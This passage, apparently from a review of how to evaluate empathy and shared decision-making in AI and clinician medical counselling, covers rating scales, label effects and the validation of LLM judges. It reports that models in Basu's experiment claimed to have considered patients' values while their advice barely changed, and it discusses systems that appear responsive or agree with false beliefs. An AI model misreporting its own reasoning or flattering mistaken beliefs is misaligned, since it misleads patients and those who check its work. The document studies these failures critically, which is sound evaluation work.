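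A correlation alone can't prove a halo effect, because some answers are better in several ways at once. Raters can also judge these qualities separately. In one case from the Reddit study, a person had hit their head on a metal bar while running. A doctor replied with a list of warning signs, and the three clinicians rated its information slightly above ChatGPT's (4.67 versus 4.33) but its empathy far below (2.33 versus 4.67). All three still preferred ChatGPT's reply overall.

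To test for a halo effect, an evaluator can change one quality of a reply and see whether ratings of the others change. For the statin patient, the evaluator could write two replies with identical facts about muscle pain, one of which also acknowledges the patient's fear, and have a separate group rate each for accuracy. If the sympathetic reply is rated more accurate, its warmth has influenced a judgement that should depend only on the facts. The evaluator could also insert a false statement about muscle damage and check whether the empathy rating falls.

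Longer questionnaires don't necessarily avoid the problem. In the Brazilian study by Bernardo and colleagues, a single factor accounted for 77% of the variation in patients' answers to the ten CARE questions. Patients who felt their doctor had listened also tended to approve of the plan. A high score on CARE's planning question is therefore weak evidence of a good plan, so the evaluator still has to read the plan.

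### Patients reading about their own care

*Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic et al., 2025) came closer to measuring whether patients felt understood. At an emergency eye clinic in Split, Croatia, 129 patients each read two explanations of their own diagnosis and treatment. Their ophthalmologist wrote one, and GPT-5 wrote the other from the same clinical facts. Both had the same layout and a target length of 130 to 150 words, and the patients weren't told who wrote which. They rated each text's tone, whether it made them feel understood, and whether it addressed their concerns.

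On average, the patients rated the doctors' texts 4.30 out of 5 for empathy and GPT-5's texts 3.97. Ratings of clarity, trust and intention to follow the advice did not differ significantly, and the patients split almost evenly on which text they preferred.

This reverses the usual result, but the study differed from the earlier ones. Its patients were reading about themselves, and the two texts were similar in length. The doctors also had an advantage, because they had met the patients and might have remembered what worried them. GPT-5 received only a short summary of the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, and had to fill in a fixed template. An AI system that had talked to the patient might do better.

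Some research suggests that clinicians and AI write better explanations together than alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for hypothetical intensive care cases. An estimated 85% of their empathy ratings for physician-revised AI drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 43% for physicians alone and 42% for AI alone. Fifteen people from outside health care also rated the texts, but no rater was reading about their own relative.

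### When people know that it is AI

Raters in most of these studies didn't know who had written what, but patients who use a counselling system usually know that it is AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested whether this knowledge matters. In two experiments, 2,280 people read the same answers to medical questions on subjects such as giving up smoking. The researchers told each participant that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI.

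People rated the answers as more empathic and more reliable when they thought a doctor had written them alone than when they thought AI was involved. The differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for empathy in the first experiment. Answers labelled as the work of a doctor and AI together, which was the true label, were rated no higher than those labelled as AI alone. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had played a part. The label made no difference to how easy they found the answers to understand.

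Ruben and colleagues varied both the real author and the stated one. They showed 1,454 American adults a question from the Reddit study with one reply, and asked them to imagine that they were the patient. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

| | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

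The text made a difference of about 1 point and the label about 0.3, so ChatGPT's replies kept most of their advantage when people knew ChatGPT had written them. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern. The label also affected ratings of the information's quality, even though the information was identical.

More recent findings are similar. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) reports that Rubin and colleagues found, across nine studies with 6,282 participants, that people considered identical AI replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Those studies were about emotional support, not medical advice. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) tested credibility instead of empathy. People found advice from a nurse somewhat more credible than advice from AI, but whether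 the advice matched their expectations mattered more. This is a concern because the statin patient might find a system more credible if it agreed that statins ruin everyone's muscles.

The label can also affect opinions of human doctors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a fictional physician. The physician's empathy rating was 4.00 among those who read nothing about AI and 3.80 among those who read that the physician used AI for administrative work, which has little to do with how a doctor treats patients.

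Hiding the source doesn't fully remove this bias, because raters may guess it. The mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) were about as accurate as chance at guessing who had written psychological advice, but they gave better ratings to the texts they believed an expert had written. Evaluators who run a blind comparison should therefore also ask raters for their guesses. A blind comparison is still the best way to compare wording, but evaluators who want to estimate how patients will respond in practice have to tell patients what they are talking to.

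### Whether a system without feelings can be empathic

Many people would object to scoring an AI system for empathy. On this view, sympathy comforts people because someone else is affected by their trouble and chooses to respond. A system without feelings can produce the same words, but it only imitates empathy, and a patient comforted by them has misunderstood what is happening. The Topol Review, a 2019 report for the British government, called empathy and compassion an essential human skill that AI cannot replicate.

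*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) replies that this is a stricter standard than health care normally uses. Definitions there usually require a clinician to understand what a patient feels and communicate that understanding, which a system could plausibly do. One can also argue that counselling exists for the patient's sake. If the statin patient feels able to mention their uncle, gets an honest answer about muscle pain, and makes a decision they are happy with, it is hard to see what they lose because the system felt nothing. The Brazilian studies found that even with human doctors, patients' experience had little to do with how empathic the doctors considered themselves.

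The reply seems right for scoring, since an evaluator can't observe what a doctor or a system feels. But it implies that evaluators should measure the patient's experience and benefit, and onlookers' ratings of a transcript measure neither. A patient may also feel understood without benefiting, for example when a system agrees with their mistaken belief about statins. Whether clinicians' empathy improves health is a separate question that requires evidence about patients' later outcomes.

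Part of the objection holds even if feelings don't matter. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites a philosophical analysis in which Kreitmair distinguishes empathic expression from mutual recognition and from the responsibilities of a clinical relationship. A doctor who tells the statin patient "We'll keep an eye on your legs" takes on a duty to follow up. If a system writes the same sentence and nobody follows up, the patient may be left waiting for a call.

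Evaluators can account for this in a rubric without settling what a system feels. They could deduct marks when a system claims to have feelings or experiences, and when it promises support that nobody has arranged. For example, a system would lose marks for telling the statin patient "I know exactly how you feel", but not for saying "Many people worry about this, and here is the number to ring if your legs start to ache", as long as the phone line is staffed.

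## Measuring shared decision-making

A patient considering a statin can have a sympathetic conversation and still have no say in the decision. Researchers measure how much say the patient had by listening to the conversation, asking the patient about it, or examining the decision itself. These methods often produce different results for the same consultation.

### What observers score

Observers often use one of the two OPTION scales, whose name comes from "observing patient involvement". A trained rater works from a recording or transcript and gives the clinician 0 to 4 points for each of several behaviours. The older scale, OPTION-12, has twelve items, such as listing the options, asking how involved the patient wants to be, and saying when to review the decision. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, a study that used the scale, gives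 the formula for the total:

OPTION-12 score = sum of the item scores ÷ 12 × 25

The total runs from 0 to 100, and one more point on a single item adds about 2.

OPTION-5 is a shorter version that focuses on options and preferences. In the *Observer OPTION 5 Manual*, Elwyn, Grande and Barr (2018) base the five items on the three-talk model and give sample phrases for each score.

| Item | What the clinician does | What earns 1 point | What earns 4 points |
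|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Options exist | Points out or confirms that there are alternatives, or that there is a decision to make | A passing remark that there are a couple of ways to go | Explaining that the alternatives differ, offering to go through them, and wanting to hear the patient's priorities |
| 2. Support | Promises to help the patient learn about the options and weigh them | "Let's work together" | Recognising that the information can be overwhelming, and promising to make it clear and compare the options with the patient |
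| 3. Information | Describes the reasonable options, including doing nothing, or checks that the patient understands them | Naming the options and starting to describe them | Giving benefits, harms and how likely they are, then using teach-back |
| 4. Preferences | Asks how the patient sees the options, or supports a preference they volunteer | "What did you think?" | Asking what appealed to the patient or worried them, and explaining why that matters |
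| 5. Using preferences | Builds the preferences into the decision, or into a decision to wait | Assuming that the patient is happy with one option and going ahead | Summing up the preference and the reason for it, checking both, and inviting the patient to add more |

A 0 means that the clinician made no effort, 2 means basic phrases and 3 means substantive ones. The total is out of 20, so

OPTION-5 score = sum of the item scores × 5

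If the patient brings up the alternatives first, the clinician can still earn the points by agreeing that they need discussion. Most consultations contain more than one decision, so one rater marks where each decision begins and ends, and two raters then score each decision independently. They practise on five consultations at a time until their scores agree well enough (an intraclass correlation above 0.6). An LLM judge could apply the same scale if it agreed as closely with trained raters.

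When a decision takes several conversations with the same clinician, the rater keeps the best score for each item. Evaluators of AI systems may often need this rule. In *More than Decision Support*, a four-week diary study of 25 patients, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that patients used language models at many stages of their care, including before and after seeing a clinician. If the statin patient discussed their worries with a system on Monday and chose on Thursday, a rater who read only Thursday's transcript would score the system too low.

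### Scoring a statin conversation

Imagine that a system tells the statin patient they have a decision to make, because they could take the tablet or leave it for now, and offers to help them think it through. It explains that 100 in 1,000 people like them have a heart attack or stroke within ten years without the tablet, compared with 75 with it. It also says how often statins cause muscle pain and asks whether it should explain anything again. Then it asks, "What do you think?" The patient replies that they see the point, but would hate taking a tablet every day and would rather wait a year. The system answers that many people feel this way at first, and that the best plan is to start tonight.

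| Item | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Options exist | 2 | It states the choice plainly but doesn't say why people might choose differently |
| 2. Support | 1 | It makes one brief offer of help |
| 3. Information | 3 | It covers benefits, harms and how likely they are, and invites questions, but doesn't use teach-back |
| 4. Preferences | 1 | It asks only a bare question |
| 5. Using preferences | 0 | Its recommendation ignores the answer |

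The total is 7, which gives an OPTION-5 score of 35, a little above the average for human clinicians, even though the patient's answer made no difference to the recommendation. If the system had instead ended with "You can see the benefit, but a daily tablet bothers you more, so you'd rather look at this again next year. Is that right?", the last item would have earned 3 points and the score would have risen to 50.

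OPTION-5 adds up its item scores, so good information can make up for ignoring the patient. An evaluator should therefore publish the fifth item separately. MedConsultBench's index of shared decision-making behaviour has no equivalent item. OPTION-5 also measures effort, so a rater who doesn't know the evidence could give 3 points for incorrect information.

### How human clinicians score

Bresser, Duarte-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing shared decision-making in clinical practice*, reviewed 174 studies covering almost 20,000 real consultations. Clinicians averaged 25.1 on OPTION-12 and 31.8 on OPTION-5 where nobody had tried to improve shared decision-making. A 2015 review found an average of 23 on OPTION-12, so usual practice has hardly changed. After training, decision aids or similar measures, the averages were 38.4 on OPTION-12 and 47.7 on OPTION-5.

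An OPTION-5 score of 31.8 averages about 1.3 points per item, slightly better than minimal effort, so a system could score higher without involving the patient well. Nobody has established how big a difference in score matters to patients.

Scores also vary widely around these averages. Hospital specialists scored higher than primary care clinicians, perhaps because their consultations more often deal with a single decision that has obvious trade-offs. In *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?*, Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues (2025) found a median of 16 among family doctors without special training, with study averages from 1.5 to 57.2. *Practices and perspectives of patients and healthcare professionals on shared decision-making* reports a much higher average, 51 on OPTION-5, in 29 consultations about kidney disease.

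Longer consultations tended to score higher. In the studies that Bresser and colleagues could compare, each extra minute was associated with about 0.45 more points on OPTION-5, after adjusting for the setting and the type of decision. A chatbot doesn't have other patients waiting, so part of any lead over doctors could come from having more time. Evaluators should therefore record how long each conversation took. The review also excluded simulated patients, so its averages are a poor comparison for a system tested on them.

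*Patient Characteristics and the Extent to Which Clinicians Involve Patients* (Keij, Branda and colleagues, 2024) offers a closer comparison for the statin patient. It pooled ten American studies, including one about whether to take a statin, with 1,614 patients in total. Clinicians averaged 29.0 on OPTION-12 in usual care and 36.7 when they had a conversation tool, such as a risk calculator, to use with the patient. In usual care, they scored 6.5 points higher with the most educated patients than with the least educated, but this gap almost disappeared with the tool. An evaluator could check for the same gap by varying only the statin patient's level of education.

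Clinicians almost never ask how involved a patient wants to be. In *Clinicians' Involvement of Patients in Decision Making*, which compared public and private practice, every consultation scored 0 on this item. Family doctors discussing antibiotics averaged 0.1 out of 4 on it in *Shared decision making and antibiotic benefit-harm conversations*, and the subject never came up in the consultations in *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment*. A system could do better than most doctors on this item by asking one question, though it would also have to act on the answer.

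### What patients report

The shortest questionnaire for patients, CollaboRATE, has three questions. Barr, Thompson and colleagues developed it in consultation with patients (*The Psychometric Properties of CollaboRATE*, 2014). According to *A Mobile Phone App to Support Young People in Making Shared Decisions*, the protocol of a study that uses it, patients rate how hard the clinician tried to explain the health issue, to hear what they care about most, and to take that into account when deciding on the next step. The ten-point scale runs from no effort to every effort. The statin patient in the example might give the system a high mark on the first question and a low one on the third.

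The SDM-Q-9 is more detailed. Patients rate their agreement with nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and

SDM-Q-9 score = sum of the ratings ÷ 45 × 100

The statements follow the order of a consultation. The first few are that the doctor made clear there was a decision to make, asked how the patient wanted to take part, and said there were different options. The next are that the doctor explained the advantages and disadvantages, helped the patient understand, and asked which option they preferred. The last are that the doctor and patient weighed the options, chose one together, and agreed on what to do next.

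A patient who rates every statement 4 produces a score of 80, as does one who gives 5 to the first seven statements, 1 to choosing together and 0 to agreeing on the next step. The second pattern resembles the experience of the statin patient, where the system did most of the right things and then overruled the patient. Developers who use the questionnaire for an AI system have to replace "my doctor" in each statement, and should check that patients still understand the reworded statements as intended.

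### How far observers and patients agree

Baghus, Giroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents*, compared three ratings of the same 98 consultations with 20 trainee family doctors in the Netherlands. Observers gave the trainees an average of 19.1 on OPTION-5, the trainees gave themselves 56.9 on a doctors' version of the SDM-Q-9, and patients gave them 73.3 on the SDM-Q-9.

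The gap between 19 and 73 is hard to interpret because one scale measures effort and the other measures agreement. The correlation of only 0.21 is more informative, because it means that the consultations observers rated highly were often not the ones patients rated highly. Careless scoring is an unlikely explanation, since the observers agreed closely with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.87).

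*Shared Decision-Making (SDM) for Female SUI*, a study of women with stress incontinence in three countries, found a similar pattern. When observers scored a consultation ten points higher on OPTION-5, the patient's SDM-Q-9 score averaged only 0.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians' self-ratings followed the observers' scores more closely and averaged 4.8 points higher.

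Some evidence points the other way. *Impact of a Decision Aid on Perceptions of Shared Decision-Making*, a small study of shoulder pain, found that observers' OPTION-12 scores and patients' SDM-Q-9 scores correlated at 0.87 before a decision aid was introduced and 0.89 afterwards. But these figures come from only 18 and 16 consultations, respectively. CollaboRATE had no clear relationship with either measure, although a sample this small would not reliably reveal a moderate one.

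Patients and observers may disagree because they have different information. If nobody tells the statin patient that not taking the tablet is a reasonable option, the patient can't notice the omission and may sincerely report that the doctor explained the options. An observer with a checklist will notice it, but won't know what the patient already knew, or whether a question that sounded perfunctory on the recording felt to the patient like a real invitation.

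An evaluator needs both patients' and observers' ratings. When patients' ratings are high and observers' are low, the evaluator can simply ask patients what else they could have chosen. If most can't name an alternative, their satisfaction is weak evidence that they shared in the decision.

### Judging the decision itself

The Decisional Conflict Scale measures how unsure patients are about a choice. They respond to 16 statements about whether they feel certain, informed, supported, clear about what matters to them, and satisfied that they are choosing well. Each answer is scored from 0 to 4, and the average multiplied by 25 gives a total score from 0 (no conflict) to 100.

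Patients who report more shared decision-making tend to report less decisional conflict. The correlation between the SDM-Q-9 and the conflict scale was −0.54 in *Shared decision making and decisional conflict in the Management of Vestibular Schwannoma*, a study of people with a benign tumour near the ear. It was −0.58 among 131 patients in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Japanese 9-Item Shared Decision-Making Questionnaire*. The Japanese patients completed both questionnaires straight after the consultation, so a good impression of the doctor could have improved both scores. In the tumour study, physicians' own ratings of how well they had shared the decision did not correlate with their patients' conflict.

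Low decisional conflict isn't always a good sign. A patient who is certain that statins damage everyone's muscles may feel no conflict about declining them. If a system corrects this belief and the patient realises for the first time that they have a real choice, their conflict could go up because the conversation went well.

Researchers measure decision regret weeks or months after the decision, usually with a scale of five statements, such as that the decision was right and that the patient would make it again. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* linked regret to decisional conflict. But regret also depends on luck. If the statin patient makes a well-informed decision to decline and has a stroke three years later, they may regret a decision that was reasonable when they made it. Simulated patients can't provide evidence about regret.

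The most demanding standard is decision quality, which requires a decision to be informed and in line with the patient's values. To measure it, an evaluator tests whether the patient knows the main facts, asks them to rate how much each consequence matters, and compares the ratings with their choice. If the statin patient gives 9 out of 10 to avoiding a daily tablet and 5 to lowering their risk from 10% to 7.5%, only declining fits their ratings.

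decision quality = patients who are informed and whose choice fits their values ÷ all patients

Suppose 100 people discuss a statin with a system, 70 pass the knowledge test, and 56 of those 70 choose in line with their ratings. Decision quality is then 56%, regardless of how many people took the statin. This measure treats informed acceptance and informed refusal alike, which is appropriate when the right choice depends on the patient's preferences.

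Measuring values is the difficult part. Comparing 9 with 5 assumes that the patient uses the numbers consistently and that only those two consequences matter. Patients may also adjust their ratings to justify a choice they have already made, so it is better to ask before they decide. Even then, a mismatch could mean that the questionnaire left out something important, such as a promise to a spouse.

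### Whether the advice changes with the patient's values

OPTION-5's fifth item depends on a rater's impression of whether the clinician used the patient's preferences. A system can give this impression even when it would give every patient the same advice. For example, it might say, "Since you dislike daily tablets, I'd suggest a statin, which is only one a day," but also recommend a statin to someone who doesn't mind tablets. To check whether preferences affect the advice, the evaluator has to repeat the case with different preferences and compare the recommendations.

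In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) did this with four models. An automated search of 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, produced 22 short cases, and the experiment used two. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

Each case ran once with no stated preference and twelve times with a sentence from the patient. These sentences covered both ends of six scales:

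| What the sentence was about | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Wants to hear every option and decide | Wants to be told what to do |
| Quality or length of life | Quality matters more | Live as long as possible |
| Risk | Accepts more risk for a better result | Wants the safest option |
| Burden | Can manage a complex plan | Needs a simple plan |
| Cost | Cost doesn't matter | Prefers cheaper options |
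| Type of treatment | Natural approaches first | Conventional medicine |

Two cases, 13 conditions and four models made 104 trials. In each one, the model acted as an assistant to a physician. It wrote a recommendation, rated how aggressive the recommendation was from 1 to 5, and stated whether it had acknowledged the patient's values. The shift for each preference was

shift = |rating with the preference − rating without it| ÷ 4

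where 4 is the largest possible change. If a model rated its recommendation 3 without a preference and 2 for a patient who wanted the safest option, the shift was 0.25. For eight of the twelve sentences, Basu also specified in advance whether the treatment should become more or less aggressive.

| Model | Average rating with no preference | Mean shift, as a share of the possible range | Moved in the expected direction |
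|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 8 of 8 |

The models' self-reported rate of acknowledging the patient's values was 100% in trials that included a preference, but their ratings moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu also describes this movement as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which can't be right because 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4 is 13% to 27%. Dividing by 4 a second time gives the lower figures.

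Basu concludes that a model's assurance that it considered the patient's values can hide a recommendation that barely changed. The experiment supports this conclusion as a warning. The 100% rate at which models reported considering preferences is especially weak evidence of good counselling, because the instructions required the models to consider them and to report in a yes-or-no field whether they had.

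It is harder to say whether a mean shift of 13% to 27% is too small. Four of the twelve sentences, those about autonomy and burden, weren't supposed to change how aggressive the treatment was, and they bring the average down. Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations were also gentle to begin with, at 2.0, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could move the rating by one point at most. The rating moved by two points for the patient who wanted to live as long as possible, but not at all for the patient who put quality of life first. The lack of movement counted as a failure, although the original advice may already have suited that patient.

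In the chest discomfort case, a system may be right not to change its recommendation, because some patients with that symptom need prompt tests whatever their attitude to risk. GPT-5.2 moved in the expected direction for only half of the eight sentences in this case, but one would have to read the recommendations to tell how many of the other four were mistakes.

Basu then tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions on the same case. Asking the model to list the patient's values before answering didn't help. The mean shift went from 17% to 15%, and the number of moves in the expected direction stayed at four out of eight. Making the model score each treatment against several criteria raised that number to five, as did making it describe its own default leanings first. Showing it examples, or asking what it would advise a patient with the opposite values, increased the size of the shift but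 not the number in the expected direction. The sixth change sent the recommendation to a second model acting as an ethics auditor, but the experiment never used the auditor's comments to revise the recommendation, so it didn't properly test whether an auditor helps. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The design of this pilot is more useful than its scores, which come from two cases and a single run of each combination. The models graded the aggressiveness of their own recommendations, and no clinician checked the grades. A model could change its advice without changing its grade, or the reverse. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the table may not reflect how current systems behave.

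An evaluator could adapt it for the statin patient by keeping the 10% risk the same and changing only what the patient says. In one version, the patient watched a parent live with the effects of a stroke and would gladly take a tablet to make one less likely. In another, the patient would feel like an invalid if they took a tablet every day. Clinicians could then try to match each piece of advice to the version that produced it, without being told which is which. If they do no better than chance, the preferences have had no visible effect. The test should also change a detail that ought not to affect the medical advice, such as the patient's favourite football team, to catch a system whose advice varies at random.

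### When a single standard fails

A rubric for shared decision-making assumes that patients want to share decisions and that there is a choice to make. Emanuel and Emanuel's four models of the clinician-patient relationship, which Zohny and colleagues used to vary GPT-4's counselling style, cover a wider range of situations. Each model could suit the statin patient at some points and serve them poorly at others.

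| Model | What the clinician does | When it could suit the statin patient | How it could fail them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Judges what is best and steers the patient towards it | They have crushing chest pain and need an ambulance | It overrides their dislike of daily tablets |
| Informative | Supplies the facts and leaves the choice to the patient | They know what they care about and want the figures | They feel lost among the numbers |
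| Interpretive | Helps the patient work out what they value | They can't explain why tablets bother them so much | The clinician reads their own values into the patient's uncertainty |
| Deliberative | Argues, without coercion, for the course that seems most worthwhile | They want an honest opinion, as from a well-informed friend | They find it hard to disagree, or stop coming |

Zohny and colleagues point out that personality, culture, the emotional effect of illness and how well patients understand medical information influence which style patients prefer. The same patient may also need different styles as treatment goes on. The researchers suggest letting patients choose, but acknowledge that many won't know which style they prefer. OPTION-5 rewards something close to the interpretive model, so a clinician who correctly tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance would score close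 to 0.

Cases with only one acceptable option don't belong in an average of shared decision-making scores. The boundary is disputed, however. The systematic review *For which decisions is Shared Decision Making considered appropriate?* identified four characteristics of decisions for which researchers disagreed about whether sharing was appropriate. An evaluator could have clinicians identify the cases with one acceptable option beforehand and exclude them from the average. A few of those cases should stay in the test, scored separately on whether the system says plainly what to do and why, without inventing alternatives to seem balanced. A patient with capacity can still refuse, but the system needn't present refusal as an equally good choice.

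Other patients have a real choice but would rather not make it. One of Basu's sentences was "I trust your judgment; please tell me what to do and keep options simple." It produced a mean shift of only 3%, which is no cause for concern, because the patient was asking for a different kind of conversation, not for gentler or stronger treatment. The number of options the models presented would have been a better measure. The models reported that number in every trial, but the study did not use it as an outcome measure.

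If the statin patient says this, reciting every option and insisting that they choose would put a theory of autonomy ahead of the patient. Immediately telling them to take the tablet would be hasty, since the best advice depends on things only they know. A good system could ask how much a daily tablet would bother them and how they feel about the risk of a stroke, then recommend an option and explain why. It should also make clear that they can change their mind. A rubric could accept this as shared decision-making because the patient's values still determine the advice, even though the patient has left the system to weigh them.

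A preference based on a false belief is harder to score. The fourth item of OPTION-5 rewards a clinician for being supportive when patients state a preference. Read literally, it could reward a system that supports the statin patient's decision to avoid a drug that "ruins everyone's muscles". The fifth item is safer because its scoring notes refer to *informed* preferences. An evaluator can write a rubric that requires the system to find out what the patient believes, correct any false belief, and then ask again what they would like to do. A system that does this earns full marks whether or not the patient changes their mind. But if the patient still misunderstands at the end, the refusal isn't yet informed, and further explanation shouldn't count as pressure.

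A system may also have a built-in preference. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4 in the chest discomfort case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2. A patient who says nothing about their values could therefore get quite different advice from different models. Zohny and colleagues cite an older example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life and not by quality of life. Critics called this "machine paternalism".

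Developers can also introduce such a default through a system's instructions. Di Palma and colleagues warn that a system told to take an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one told to take the patient's, even when the medical facts are identical. Basu wants his measurements to help fill in labels that disclose a model's default values, an idea from a 2026 consensus statement on AI in health care. Given his results, such labels would need to cover each area of medicine separately, because GPT-5.2 rated its default recommendation one point higher in the heart case than in the cancer case.

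The statin patient's doctor could learn from a label which way a system tends to lean, but the label wouldn't change that tendency. Basu's set-up required every model to recommend something even when it had no information about the patient's wishes. A system that talks to the patient directly can ask, so a test of its defaults should leave the patient's values out of the opening message and record whether the system asks about them before recommending anything.

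## Checking whether an automated grader can be trusted

The counselling scores in MedConsultBench and PatientAgentBench, like the grades in Basu's experiment, are only as good as the models that gave them. An evaluator can check a judge against people in five steps:

1. Sample conversations that range from very good to very bad and include different kinds of patient.
2. Have at least two clinicians score each one independently, using the judge's rubric but without seeing its scores or the system's name. Ask patients to score what only they can judge, such as whether they felt understood.
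3. Measure how well the clinicians agree with each other, then settle their disagreements.
4. Compare the judge's scores with the settled ones.
5. Repeat the comparison for each quality and each group of patients.

Evaluators often adjust a judge's instructions until its scores look right. They should do this on one batch of conversations and report agreement on another, because the adjusted instructions may work only for the conversations used to tune them.

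Qiao and colleagues followed much of this procedure for MedConsultBench. For each quality that a judge scores, two clinicians rated 200 examples. A third, more senior clinician decided when the two gave opposite yes-or-no answers or differed by more than one point on a scale. But no patients gave ratings, and the paper reports only one agreement figure per quality, so a judge could do well overall and still misread terse patients, for instance by taking the statin patient's reluctant "Fine" as agreement. Checking each group separately would also take more data. The margins of error were about ±0.06 to ±0.07 with 200 examples and would be roughly twice as wide with 50.

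### Kappa and weighted kappa

Suppose a clinician and a judge read 100 conversations with statin patients and decide whether the system asked what mattered to the patient.

| | Clinician: yes | Clinician: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Judge: no | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 conversations out of 100, which sounds good. But both usually say yes, so they would often agree even if their answers were unrelated. Kappa corrects for this:

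chance agreement = 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

The low kappa reflects a serious weakness. The system failed to ask in 20 conversations, and the judge noticed only five of them.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on a scale, where 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. Weighted kappa counts large gaps more heavily. The usual version squares them, so a gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of four points as 16:

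weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

Many studies report a correlation instead, which can be high even when the judge consistently scores above clinicians. If clinicians' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 4 and the judge always scored one point higher, the correlation would be 1, but weighted kappa would be 0.71.

In MedConsultBench, the automated judge's weighted kappa with the clinicians' settled scores was 0.72 for adherence counselling and 0.69 for shared decision-making. Between the two clinicians, it was 0.79 and 0.77, respectively. Shared decision-making had the lowest agreement of the seven judged measures, both between the clinicians and between the judge and the clinicians, so it seems hard for clinicians as well as the judge to score.

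These figures suggest that the judge is almost as consistent with clinicians as they are with each other, but the comparison favours the judge. The clinicians' figure compares two sets of individual scores, each with its own errors, whereas the judge's figure uses scores after the third clinician had removed some of those errors. Comparing the judge with each clinician separately would be fairer. Qiao and colleagues also tested whether a judge gives the same score twice, but only on three other measures.

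Whether 0.7 is good enough depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. Random errors largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of conversations, so such a judge may be adequate for comparing two systems. It is much less suitable for deciding whether one conversation with the statin patient was acceptable. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as scoring long replies too highly.

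### Agreement within one point

Vatanparvar and colleagues checked PatientAgentBench's two judges on 75 conversations. Eight clinicians gave about 500 scores without seeing the judges' scores or the models' names. The judges' average was within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of conversations, depending on the dimension.

On a five-point scale, this is a lenient test. If two raters choose scores at random, there are 25 equally likely pairs. Five of them match exactly and eight differ by one point, so the raters agree within one point 13 times out of 25, or 52% of the time. Chance agreement is even higher when raters rarely use the bottom of the scale:

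| How each rater's scores are spread | Within one point by chance |
|---|---|
| Evenly from 1 to 5 | 52% |
| Evenly from 3 to 5 | 78% |
| 10% at 3, 60% at 4 and 30% at 5 | 94% |

PatientAgentBench's ordinary scores probably resemble the lower rows, at least for the best models, because the rubric gives a 4 by default when a routine case offers little to assess. But for the check, the researchers chose conversations from across the scale, giving priority to the extremes, so chance agreement there was probably closer to half. The judges did clearly better than that, and they roughly matched or exceeded the clinicians' agreement with each other.

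Scores within one point of each other count as agreement, even if the clinicians fail a conversation with a 2 and the judges pass it with a 3. The clinicians had also practised for three rounds, and after each round the researchers examined where the clinicians' scores differed from the judges'. This may have moved the clinicians' scoring towards the judges'. Because shared decision-making has no separate score, the check doesn't show how well the judges assess it.

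### Automated OPTION scores

Several groups have tried to automate the scoring of shared decision-making in recorded consultations. *Automating the Observer OPTION-5 measure of shared decision making* (Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues, 2025) used 287 transcripts of 12 surgeons discussing treatment with women who had early breast cancer. Two trained raters had already scored the recordings. The researchers used 40 transcripts to refine the models' instructions and the other 247 to test six models, all now old.

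GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.64 between its total scores and the raters' average. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.59, but the smaller GPT-4o mini reached only 0.20. Detailed descriptions and examples of each score helped, as did scoring all five items together. When GPT-4o scored one item at a time, it often counted statements that belonged to another item.

Selvaraj and colleagues describe 0.64 as 83% of the possible maximum, because the two raters' own scores had a correlation of 0.77. But they compared the models with the raters' average, which is more reliable than either rater alone. If the raters' errors were independent, a perfect judge could reach

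√(2 × 0.77 ÷ (1 + 0.77)) = 0.93

GPT-4o achieved 69% of that, so it had more room to improve than the published percentage suggests. The surgeons' scores also varied widely, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among several similar AI systems.

Performance differed greatly between items:

| OPTION-5 item | Correlation between the two raters | Correlation between GPT-4o and the raters' average |
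|---|---|---|
| Options exist | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Support | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Information | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Preferences | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Using preferences | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Disagreement between the raters may explain some of the weak results, but not the weak result for information, on which the raters agreed well. An evaluator who checked only the total score would miss these weak results. GPT-4o's scores were also slightly high, by about 0.25 points on the scale from 0 to 4.

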